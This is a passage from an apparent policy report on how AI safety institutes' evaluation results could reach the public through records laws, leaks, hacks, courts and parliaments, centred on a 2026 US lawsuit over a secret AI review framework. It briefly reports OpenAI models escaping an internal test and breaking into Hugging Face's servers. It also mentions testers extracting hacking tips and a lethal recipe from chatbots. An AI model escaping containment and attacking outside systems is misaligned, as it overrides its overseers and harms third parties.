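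An unclassified AISI report is probably more exposed at CAISI than at any other institute in the network, at least for the finding about the company network and any non-commercial emails. US law strongly protects information that foreign governments share in confidence, but only if it is classified or held by certain departments, and CAISI's department, Commerce, is not one of them.

The most-open-recipient rule is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes a report is either released or withheld in full. Officials normally redact parts of a report and release the rest, and different governments redact different parts. After the launch, CAISI might release the finding, the Commission some general conclusions, and the Cabinet Office the scores. The journalist could combine the three versions and learn more than any one government had agreed to disclose. A sender should therefore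 consider what the recipients' releases would reveal in combination.

Restrictions on who can apply make little difference, because someone who is barred can ask a local reporter to file the request. An Irish citizen living in London could apply in Australia, France or Japan, but not in India or Kenya, where only citizens have the right. Canada accepts requests only from citizens, permanent residents and people who are in the country.

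### After another country has released the report

If the Cabinet Office releases the report, Canada would find it difficult to justify withholding it. Canada's protection for foreign confidences doesn't cover information the sender has made public, and the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada reads the Act as then requiring disclosure unless another exemption applies. Australia's exemption remains available, but it would be odd to use it for a document that anyone can download from a British website.

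American agencies can withhold records for longer. The D.C. Circuit held that a foreign government cannot waive a US agency's right to claim an exemption, according to the Department of Justice's *Mobley v. CIA* (2015). The requester had pointed to a similar document filed in a Yemeni court. Under the test quoted in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. CIA*, an earlier disclosure defeats the exemption for classified records only if it matches the requested information, is as specific, and is "official and documented".

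Exemption 4 would no longer protect a developer's documents once AISI had released them. In a dispute over which subprime lenders the bank Wachovia had dealt with, a trial judge ordered the Federal Reserve Board to check public securities filings. The Board then had to release whatever information was already public, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2006).

OAIC's guidance says that formally releasing a leaked record can still do further damage. Australia's foreign ministry had argued for this distinction between leaks and official releases in its comments on a draft (DFAT 2023). On this view, Australian officials could refuse to release an AISI report that newspapers had already printed.

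A refusal can still matter to the requester after a release elsewhere, because it can keep the redacted passages and local officials' comments on the report secret, and can leave the requester without official confirmation that a leaked copy is genuine. In the Europol case, the Court of First Instance held that the union could challenge the Council's refusal even though the documents were already public. The union won because the Council had not properly explained its reasons.

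### Whether the recipient must consult or obey the sender

Only some recipients have to follow AISI's wishes. Canada is the most bound by them, since its officials can release the report only if AISI consents or the British government has published it. A Canadian appeal ruling from 2000 on a parallel privacy law also requires officials to make reasonable efforts to seek that consent. The judges recognised that asking every time might be impractical and suggested that governments could agree on consent in advance. AISI could give advance consent in its covering letter, for example by saying that Canada may release the headline scores once the model has launched.

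This rule gives the developer no say. AISI could consent without telling the developer, although Canada's trade-secret exemption would still cover the design documents.

In Australia officials may take an extra 30 days to consult the foreign government, but the decision is theirs. In practice the foreign ministry, DFAT, does not consult. It said that it asks its own experts on the country, and that a duty to consult would greatly increase its workload. It also said that foreign governments very rarely consult Australia about their own requests. If other foreign ministries work the same way, AISI may often learn about a release only afterwards.

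The American, British and EU authorities fall between these two. They generally consider a foreign sender's objections but can usually overrule them.

### If AISI classifies the report first

Classifying the report would change the American result most. CAISI could withhold the finding, the prompt and the emails under Exemption 1, and none of these fits Exemption 4 well. The Commission could release nothing without AISI's consent if the marking was high enough. "Official-sensitive" would probably not be enough, and Britain abolished its "confidential" level in 2014, so AISI would have to mark the report "secret".

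The marking alone would not allow officials in London or Canberra to withhold the report. UK officials would still need an exemption, and OAIC tells Australian officials to make their own assessment even when a foreign government has marked a document secret. However, the Australian exemption covers documents sent under a formal agreement on protecting classified information, and AISI would probably send this report under such an agreement.

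Classification would also reduce the number of copies. Governments normally exchange secret documents only with partners that have agreed to protect them, and few of the network's members may have both such agreements and security-cleared staff at their institutes. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggested that methods for evaluating national security risks might best be shared only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. A classified report would be safer mainly because fewer officials would have it. But Kenya, for instance, might never learn that a model on sale there can break into company networks.

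### If AISI sends only one page

A one-page summary might contain the main scores and the finding about the company network. The design documents, transcripts, prompt and emails would stay in London, so no foreign law could apply to them. The summary would leave out most of the material that could help a rival or an attacker.

CAISI would find the rest hardest to withhold. If it released the page, newspapers could report that the model can break into a company's network, without caveats like those the institutes attached to the o1 scores. AISI could reduce the problem by using a few lines of the page to explain how it ran the test and what might make the score misleading.

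The summary is also less useful, because CAISI's specialists could not check AISI's judgement against the transcripts or test whether the same prompt defeats other companies' safeguards. AISI could instead keep the full report in London and let them read it there or on a screen it controls. That would leave fewer foreign records, but readers' notes would still be subject to their own governments' laws, and under FOIA a record can count as an agency's own even if someone else stores it.

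## What governments have released when asked about AI testing

In August 2026 an American nonprofit asked four US agencies for records about the government's new system for reviewing AI models before release. Within three months it had received 132 heavily redacted pages and been refused 30 records in full. The case shows how officials treat AI-testing records more directly than rulings about hearing aids or drug trials do, although the nonprofit wanted the system's rules and not any model's results.

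### Executive Order 14409

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026), but completed evaluations are not necessarily published. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up two things. The order required them to consult NIST but does not mention CAISI.

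A classified process measures how good AI models are at hacking and sets a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it. Officials can share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is developing is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

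The nondisclosure terms give a developer good evidence of the assurance of privacy that matters under Exemption 4, but they do not make a score that officials calculated into information obtained from a company. A president's order also cannot create a new secrecy rule under Exemption 3, because it is not a statute.

The NSA's larger role probably matters more. A 1959 statute lets the NSA withhold information about its activities, classified or not, and courts have read it broadly. So a hacking score that CAISI would struggle to withhold could be easy to withhold if the NSA had produced it. The classified process covers only hacking, so the order had much less effect on whether CAISI can withhold the results of a biology test it runs by itself.

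### The halt on CAISI's reports

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among those who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's story. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models and working with other agencies.

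The reported reason for the pause was officials' growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. There is a reasonable security case for a pause. An attacker can learn from a detailed evaluation which model is worth stealing and what it does well, and outsiders might use public hacking scores to work out where the government had set its classified threshold.

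But the Journal's unnamed sources also described a dispute over responsibilities, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Protecting developers' trade secrets was not among the reported reasons.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Budd (2026) accepted much of the security case. He wrote that adversaries might steal American technology or disrupt it with malicious prompts and poisoned data, and he called the NSA's expertise critical. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had used its public reports to compare Chinese models with American ones and to warn businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its research "to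 the extent possible".

I find this convincing for the evaluations he cited, both of DeepSeek models. Those models were already available, so keeping CAISI's findings secret would do little to prevent misuse. The argument is weaker for an unreleased American model, where the report might be an attacker's first good description of what the model can do. The instruction did not stop every report, since CAISI and AISI published their joint test of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in July.

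The halt does not directly affect FOIA, because an instruction not to publish is not an exemption. Someone who asked NIST for the completed evaluations would still be entitled to an answer under the law.

### What Protect Democracy asked for

The White House told reporters on 3 August that its voluntary AI framework was finished, but declined to say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). An official reportedly said that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" documents to the public just because they were unclassified.

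Four days later Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), OSTP, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The group's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) listed six categories of records. Three covered the framework's text, its legal basis, and the companies taking part or under consideration. The other three covered the participation terms, companies and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the government had launched in July under the same executive order.

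None of the six categories covers a model's scores, transcripts or evaluation report. The group did not write to CAISI or NIST, and it later told the court it was not seeking classified information, including the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

The rules were worth requesting even without the results. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security had sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law, and within ninety minutes the company's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, were unavailable worldwide. The government then let unnamed trusted partners use Mythos 5 before lifting all the controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argued that the public could not tell whether such decisions were based on security or favouritism. Companies left out of early access could not find out why.

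FOIA gives an agency ten days to decide whether to speed up an urgent request. ONCD replied on the tenth day with a tracking number and a warning that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. OSTP replied that it could not accept requests sent as attachments and asked the group to paste the text into an email. By the end of August, the other two agencies had not acknowledged the request, according to a sworn statement by the group's counsel, *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026).

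Delays like these are common. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the FOIA backlog reached a record in the 2025 financial year and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. A developer might release several models in that time.

In its reply, ONCD at least treated the request as subject to FOIA, and it had proposed its own FOIA regulations in March. If senior CAISI officials move to the White House, FOIA should therefore still cover the records they create for ONCD.

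### The lawsuit and the redacted pages

Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on 1 September in the federal trial court in Washington (*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*). In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group accepted that the government should test frontier models rigorously but objected to its doing so under secret rules.

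The group also asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order to act before the case is decided. The draft order that Protect Democracy (2026) proposed would have required the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over the non-exempt records and an index of withheld records by 30 September. The court had not set these deadlines.

The group argued that the matter was urgent because the cyber threat law behind GOLD EAGLE was about to expire and developers were releasing new models every few weeks. It also cited a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations that OpenAI had invited in, published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts.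 The group argued that evaluators trying to prevent a repeat could not know whether the government's review tested for the same failure.

This comparison helps anyone who wants evaluation results, because it shows that outsiders can quickly publish a detailed analysis of sensitive transcripts. But OpenAI chose to give the outsiders access, and readers of the analysis did not need a right to the transcripts themselves. The comparison is weaker evidence that a government should have to release such records when the developer objects.

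Outside court, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked the president to publish the framework, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they praised the administration's wish to advance AI safely but insisted that the rules for reviewing models be public. The framework was still secret when CBS News reported on it that month in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026).

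The lawsuit sped up the release. By 15 September OSTP had produced 132 pages, which astonished Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry who had expected to wait. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the first page showed Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, were part of the conversation, but that officials had blacked out nearly everything else of interest.

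The same day, the two sides told the court that the group had narrowed its request to four categories. It now wanted the framework's text, the documents identifying the trusted partners, the records identifying the legal authority for both programmes, and whatever the government had given AI companies about the terms of joining GOLD EAGLE. Requesters often agree to narrow their requests because a shorter list gives officials fewer reasons for delay.

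### The October refusal

On 30 October, ONCD answered for all four agencies. The agencies had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would not release any of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

The government sent a withholding index with its letter. The table lists the index's contents as described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

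| Records | Pages | Dates (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, including discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

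The index lists no document described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny, a website that reports on AI disputes, found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it had reviewed by early November. The exemptions are the government's claims, and some look much stronger than others.

The most surprising claim is that the framework is classified. The letter warned that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", but the official who spoke to reporters in August had implied that the framework was unclassified. The executive order called for a classified benchmarking process but did not describe the framework as classified. The letter and the official could both be right if somebody classified the framework after the request arrived, as the rules allow. A judge would want to know who classified it and when.

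The government also has to explain how it shared classified material with companies. According to the complaint, it had shown the framework to selected AI companies, and the 28 messages about trusted partners also went to AI companies. The companies may well have cleared staff and approved systems, but the claim that the material is classified would be much harder to defend if the messages were ordinary emails to staff without clearances.

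The Exemption 3 claim looks the weakest. It relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers only technical information about threats and defences. The framework is a set of rules that the government designed for developers, and a list of customers doesn't help anyone identify an attack. The government could have a better argument for any passages that repeat technical details a company supplied, but that would not justify withholding all seven pages.

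Exemption 5 fits the draft executive order well. Officials wrote the draft nine days before the president signed the final version, and it includes a discussion involving the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice. But the draft was the only record the government offered on the legal authority for the two programmes, so Protect Democracy still has no document that states that authority. The complaint argued that courts can't review government action without being able to identify it.

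The same exemption fits the framework less well. Under a 1975 Supreme Court ruling, agencies can usually withhold the discussions that lead to a decision, but not the working law they apply. The White House has called the framework complete, which makes it look like working law. If the government gave it to companies, it is also hard to describe as an internal memorandum, for the same reason that the letters to Austria in the Lucaj case were not internal. The government's best argument is probably the presidential communications privilege, which it also claimed and which can cover final documents as well as drafts.

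Exemption 4 is the most relevant to developers. The government says it is withholding the trusted partners' names because they derive from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to ONCD. Customer lists are a standard example of commercial information, and these came from outside the government. Publishing the names would also tell hackers where they might find a powerful model before its launch.

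However, the messages record the government's own decisions about which customers to clear. The Federal Reserve lost a similar argument when it claimed that the details of its emergency loans came from the borrowers. ONCD's position is somewhat better, because every name it released would reveal part of a company's customer list. But developers sometimes announce which customers have early access, and they could not then credibly call those customers' names confidential. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, were publicly known to be among the first users of an earlier Mythos model.

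The refusal to release even part of a record may be the easiest thing to challenge. The document on how a developer applies for a review probably contains some less sensitive paragraphs. If the judge disagrees with the government about withholding even one of them, the group will get part of the document.

The index disclosed more than the 132 redacted pages did. It gave the framework's title, length and date, and showed that the government was still clearing trusted partners in mid-September. An index of CAISI's evaluation records could similarly reveal an upcoming launch to competitors if it listed a dated report on an unreleased model. An agency can sometimes avoid this by refusing to confirm or deny that a record exists, but it has to show that an exemption covers whether the record exists.

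A request for test results would raise somewhat different issues. Of these records, the 28 messages are the closest to a test file, because they are correspondence between the government and developers about unreleased models. If a court accepts that names "derived from" a company's list are exempt, CAISI could use the ruling to withhold facts that a developer supplied about its model. The ruling would not help CAISI much in withholding a score it worked out itself. If a court accepted the classification of the framework, that ruling would help CAISI withhold scores, as long as an official agreed to classify them.

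### A British minister's answer

Google DeepMind gave AISI access to its Gemini 3 model before release. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received the same access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, but British officials declined to answer.

In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the junior technology minister refused to say which models the government is testing or can use. Narayan wrote that the government "does not give a running commentary" on this because of "commercial and security sensitivities", but that AISI aims to publish results where these sensitivities allow.

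Ministers have a sensible reason to refuse such questions every time. If they confirmed the tests they could discuss, a refusal would suggest that AISI was testing something secret, and a "no" would reveal that a developer had not cooperated. But this question was about models that were already public, so an answer would not have revealed a launch early. The government also names models when it wants to. It published the o1 results with the Americans in 2024, and the technology secretary discussed AISI's work on Mythos three months after Narayan's answer.

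Because a parliamentary answer is not a decision under the UK Act, Narayan did not have to identify an exemption or weigh the public interest, and the Information Commissioner cannot review the answer. Narayan answered for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was then responsible for AISI. The Cabinet Office has since taken over that responsibility, and anyone could send it the same question as a request under the Act. To refuse the request, officials would have to identify an exemption and, unless it was absolute, weigh the public interest.

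Officials would have some good arguments. The Court of Appeal's ruling about companies that applied for licences to sell to Iran suggests that a developer's cooperation can itself be confidential. But that should not protect a developer that has itself already announced the testing, as Google DeepMind had. Officials could also argue, on security grounds, that naming the models would reveal gaps in AISI's coverage. That argument would apply even if the developer did not mind.

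If an American judge divided the seven-page framework the way the EU's General Court divided the papers on the lie-detection project, the government might withhold anything that reveals how it detects dangerous abilities and release the pages on how a developer enters the process and who makes the decision.

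## Leaks, hacks and compulsory disclosure by other routes

An exemption from a public-records law does not prevent hacks or leaks by disgruntled employees, and it offers little protection against demands from a court or a congressional committee. A developer's documents could therefore appear in a newspaper even if the law exempts them from a journalist's records request.

### Stolen vaccine files

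In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, reported that hackers had broken into its systems while it was reviewing the first covid-19 vaccines. The hackers got into one application, mainly looking for data on covid-19 products, and opened documents belonging to other organisations. EMA contacted the companies concerned. Some of the material appeared online in January. Somebody posted more than 40 megabytes from the agency's review on the dark web and sent copies to journalists and academics from anonymous accounts, according to *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), an article in the medical journal *The BMJ*.

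The most newsworthy part was the regulator's own analysis. The Pfizer vaccine depends on intact mRNA molecules. In an email of 23 November, a senior official warned that the share of intact mRNA was about 78% in batches made for clinical trials but 55% in batches proposed for sale. EMA raised two "major objections" with Pfizer. In another email two days later, the figure for the latest batches was 70–75%. EMA authorised the vaccine on 21 December.

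EMA said that the individual emails were genuine, but that the perpetrators had combined material from different mailboxes and added titles in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. The Dutch Ministry of Health's *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet* found that the leak had not so far damaged Dutch people's trust in vaccines. Reuters (2021) reported that a Dutch newspaper had blamed a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies.

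The emails also exposed EMA's dealings with other governments. They suggested that EMA, the US Food and Drug Administration and Health Canada had agreed on how much intact mRNA to require. After the emails came out, all three refused to tell *The BMJ* the figure, saying it was commercially sensitive.

Hacking is a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act, but neither law is much use against a spy who stays in Russia. A developer also can't count on stopping the press from publishing leaked results. In 2001 the US Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in the recording. British judges are more willing to grant injunctions, but in 1988 they refused to stop newspapers from reporting on *Spycatcher*, a former MI5 officer's memoir, largely because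 people could already buy it abroad.

### Other breaches of government systems

A breach at an American bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had a clearer effect on the companies whose data it held, as banks then limited the information they shared with it. Hackers had spied on more than 100 email accounts for over a year, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). The OCC discovered this in February 2025. In April, it told Congress that the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances (OCC, 2025).

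Some banks learned only from the press how serious the breach was. The regulator had also not told them whether the hackers had taken any of the reports they send it on weaknesses in their computer defences. As of mid-April, nobody had publicly established who the hackers were or what they did with the material.

JPMorgan and BNY stopped sending the regulator information electronically. Banking Dive reported that Bank of America did the same but Citi did not. The regulator's on-site examiners could still see what they needed, because a bank has to submit to examination. But a developer that lost confidence in AISI or CAISI could stop lending it models.

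Two leaks from the US Department of Homeland Security in 2026 were larger but revealed fewer business secrets. In October a website published records on more than 41,000 of the department's employees and contractors. According to Starks (2026), *Leak site publishes data on more than 41,000 DHS employees*, a hacker group calling itself the Department of Peace said it had taken the records from a login service supplied by Okta, and Okta said it had no evidence of a breach. The department said it was "aware of a potential breach" (Reuters, 2026, *Data Leak Exposes Information on over 40,000 US Homeland Security Employees*).

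The same group's leak in March covered more than 6,000 companies that work with the department, including Microsoft and Palantir. According to TechRadar, it included company names, employees' names and addresses. Their release is annoying for the companies, but these details are far from trade secrets. The October leak may even help people who use FOIA, since one researcher told Starks that officials' contact details make it easier to write a request that gets results.

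### Insiders and accidents

An American official who leaks a developer's design documents risks prison under the Trade Secrets Act. That law probably does not cover a score CAISI produced itself, so an official who leaked one might only be dismissed, unless the score was classified. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 covers damaging disclosures in listed fields such as defence and international relations, including disclosures of confidential information from another state. Leaking a confidential CAISI report in London could therefore be a crime even if leaking AISI's own coding scores would not be. EU officials have a treaty duty to keep business information secret, even after they leave their jobs.

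Executive Order 14409 calls for "insider-risk" protections when developers give the US government early access to a model. The details were still negotiable in June 2026, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). People familiar with CAISI's affairs already talk to reporters, as in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), but the stories so far have covered who is in charge rather than what the tests found.

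Governments can also leak information by accident. In 2026 the security firm GitGuardian found a public code repository containing login details for internal systems at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose specialists had helped to interpret the o1 transcripts. Answering a records request can also cause a leak. In 2023 the police in Northern Ireland replied to one with a spreadsheet that also contained the surnames and roles of some 9,500 officers and staff. An exemption does not help when officials publish the exempt page by mistake. A developer's best claim for compensation would then probably rest on any security terms in its testing agreement.

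### Legislatures, courts and whistleblowers

FOIA explicitly does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. In the 1970s Ashland Oil tried to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee its estimates of natural gas reserves. The D.C. Circuit refused to intervene in 1976, because judges presume that committees will handle secrets responsibly. The executive branch can still resist a committee by claiming executive privilege, but it usually negotiates. Once a member of Congress has a document, nobody can prosecute or sue the member for reading it out in a hearing. The secrecy clauses in the bills on CAISI exempt information from FOIA without mentioning Congress, so they would not clearly change this.

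British parliamentary committees can also demand papers. In 2018 one compelled a visiting American businessman to hand over internal Facebook documents that his company had obtained by suing Facebook in California. The California court had ordered that the documents stay sealed, but the committee published about 250 pages. No records request was involved.

In American civil cases, each side must generally produce relevant documents unless they are privileged. FOIA's exemptions are not privileges, and trade secrets have no absolute privilege, but a judge can limit who reads them, for instance to the other side's lawyers and experts. Ropes & Gray warned companies that someone could later subpoena the data they share about software flaws with the government's new clearinghouse.

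Governments can resist disclosure in court by claiming privileges such as the state-secrets privilege in the United States and public-interest immunity in Britain. A developer has fewer defences for its own copy of the evaluation results. If a hospital sued a developer over an attack carried out with the developer's model, the hospital's lawyers would ask for any warning AISI had sent the developer before launch.

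Whistleblower laws can protect an official who discloses information an agency could lawfully withhold. The US Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees who reasonably believe they are revealing lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. It does not protect disclosures to the press if the information is classified or a law specifically forbids its release. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut security on flights, because only an agency regulation prohibited the disclosure, and regulations do not count as law under the Act's exception.

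FOIA's exemptions do not themselves forbid disclosure, so a CAISI employee who told a newspaper about an unclassified finding on pathogens might be protected. If the employee also handed over the developer's design documents, the Trade Secrets Act would probably end that protection.

British law protects workers who disclose wrongdoing or danger, unless the disclosure is itself a crime. It sets stricter conditions for disclosures to the press than to a regulator. Disclosures can also come from developers' staff. Since 2016, American law has given immunity to people who confidentially pass trade secrets to a government official to report a suspected violation of law.

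### No known leak from an AI institute

No leak of evaluation results from an AI institute appears to have become public. The closest event is the July 2026 incident in which models under test acted against real people. AISI's security team discovered it after noticing unusual data transfers out of the test systems, but AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) does not mention any loss of results.

The lack of publicly known breaches is weak evidence that the results are safe. The institutes are only a few years old and, as far as outsiders can tell, have shared few full reports. Spies who steal a report have good reason to keep quiet about it, and the bank regulator did not notice its intruders for more than a year. A government that loses another government's confidential report may also stay silent, since it will usually want to handle the matter privately.

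### What a leak would cost

Leaked test questions lose their value through contamination, which can happen by accident if a company collects them from the web as training data. AISI used more than 600 private questions written by experts in one round of tests in 2024, according to Data Phoenix. Replacing them would be slow, and if several institutes used the same questions, a leak from one would spoil the test for all.

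Details of weak safeguards are more dangerous if leaked. AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They also got another model to give a recipe for a lethal mixture, and the newspaper agreed not to name that model. Raconteur reports that AISI has recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours across 22 models and found every model vulnerable.

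A thief with those records could skip the hard part of the work. That might not help an expert attacker much, if six hours is typical, but it could help an amateur a lot.

For an unreleased product, the loss is mostly one of timing, because rivals who heard about it early could adjust their own launches.

The public might benefit from the leak of a dangerous finding, as it arguably did from learning that EMA had questioned the vaccine batches. However, a leaked finding may be incomplete or fake. Altering a number in a table of scores is much easier than forging a convincing email thread, and AISI might have to publish the real table to prove the leaked one was false.

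### Whether a leak could move a share price

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so someone with early access to an evaluation result might try to profit from it. Thieves have done this before with information held by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC lets companies submit test filings to check that its EDGAR system will accept the real ones. Some companies had put their actual unpublished earnings in these files, although they did not have to.

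According to the SEC's complaint (SEC, 2019), a hacker broke into the agency's EDGAR filing system in 2016 and passed files to traders, who bought and sold ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million. The SEC sued nine defendants, and prosecutors charged two Ukrainian men in a parallel case (Department of Justice, *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme*).

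A test result is harder to trade on than an earnings figure. A high score on a hacking test suggests both that customers will find the model useful and that the government may restrict it, so a trader might not know whether to buy or sell. A finding serious enough to delay a launch is less ambiguous. If Anthropic had been publicly traded in June 2026, anyone who knew about the export-control directive a day early could have sold shares before the news came out. The effect on the share price should be smaller for Microsoft or Google's parent company, which sell many other things.

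Officials who trade on unpublished evaluation results can break insider-trading law, which Congress confirmed in 2012 applies to federal employees. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so a result that would once have become public within weeks may now stay valuable to a trader until somebody leaks it.

### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

Suppose that *n* governments hold a report, that each has the same chance *p* of leaking it in a given year, and that leaks at different governments are independent. The chance that all of them keep it secret that year is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The values of *p* in this table are invented, because nobody has published a real estimate.

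| Governments holding the report | Chance of a leak in a year if *p* is 2% | If *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% |

The risk of a leak depends as much on time as on the number of copies. With ten governments and a *p* of 2%, the chance of a leak is 64% over five years, but only about 3% over the two months before a launch. On these numbers, a developer that mainly cares about a surprise launch runs a modest risk even with wide sharing, while an institute that wants to use the same secret questions for five years should expect them to leak.

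Leaks are unlikely to be independent, though. Governments buy the same email and login software, so one flaw can expose several of them at once, and a spy agency that wants a report may attack every holder in the same month. If leaks cluster like this while each government's own risk stays at 2%, the chance of at least one leak is below the 18% in the table. It falls to 2% in the extreme case where either all ten governments leak or none does.

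Wider sharing could also raise *p*. An insider who leaks a report is harder to identify when hundreds of people in ten countries have read it, and a government that receives everyone's results becomes a more attractive target.

Some governments will also be less careful than others. If nine of them each have a 1% chance of a leak and the tenth has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one leak is again about 18%. Without the tenth it is about 9%, so one careless recipient can add as much risk as the other nine together.

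## Why developers limit sharing, and what has been tried in response

AI developers mostly cite competitors, security and legal liability when they publicly explain why they want to limit who sees test results, and they rarely mention public-records law. Some of their caution has nothing to do with governments, since they also restrict what private evaluators and even their own employees can see.

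### What developers say

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to be open about how they manage severe risks, unless this would increase the risks or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. According to Pistillo and Stix, they also promised to share more details with "trusted actors", including their home governments. The commitments neither include nor rule out sharing with other governments.

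The companies' own safety frameworks add conditions on sharing. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that it aimed to tell governments about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk, subject to confidentiality, security and concerns about proprietary information. OpenAI's 2025 framework let it redact published results to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic's 2024 policy also limited access inside the company. Most employees would get a summary of the test report without its highly sensitive parts, and a smaller group would get a nearly complete version. No public-records law covers Anthropic's internal files, so these limits must have been meant to prevent some other kind of leak.

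These frameworks leave companies a lot of freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major actions such as pausing development. It is just as hard to hold a company to a promise to share results "where appropriate".

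*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It also warns that companies will hold back if joining a sharing scheme could trigger a duty to report incidents to regulators. The brief mentions legal uncertainty about what companies may share, but not public-records law. OpenAI raised similar worries in its March 2025 submission on the US AI Action Plan and proposed protecting companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government from liability and some state laws.

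The best evidence about private negotiations concerns evaluators outside government. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that the findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. The safeguards under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. OpenAI defended making cuts to protect confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of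 the Reuters story.

### How much public-records law explains

The reported negotiations suggest that developers are not much more relaxed about sharing with private evaluators than with governments. FOIA generally does not apply to private evaluators, so records requests are probably not developers' main fear.

Developers have also shared a great deal with government institutes. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic gave government researchers access to models, training data and the classifier software that screens for dangerous requests. The companies cooperated even though AISI and CAISI have been subject to public-records laws since they were founded.

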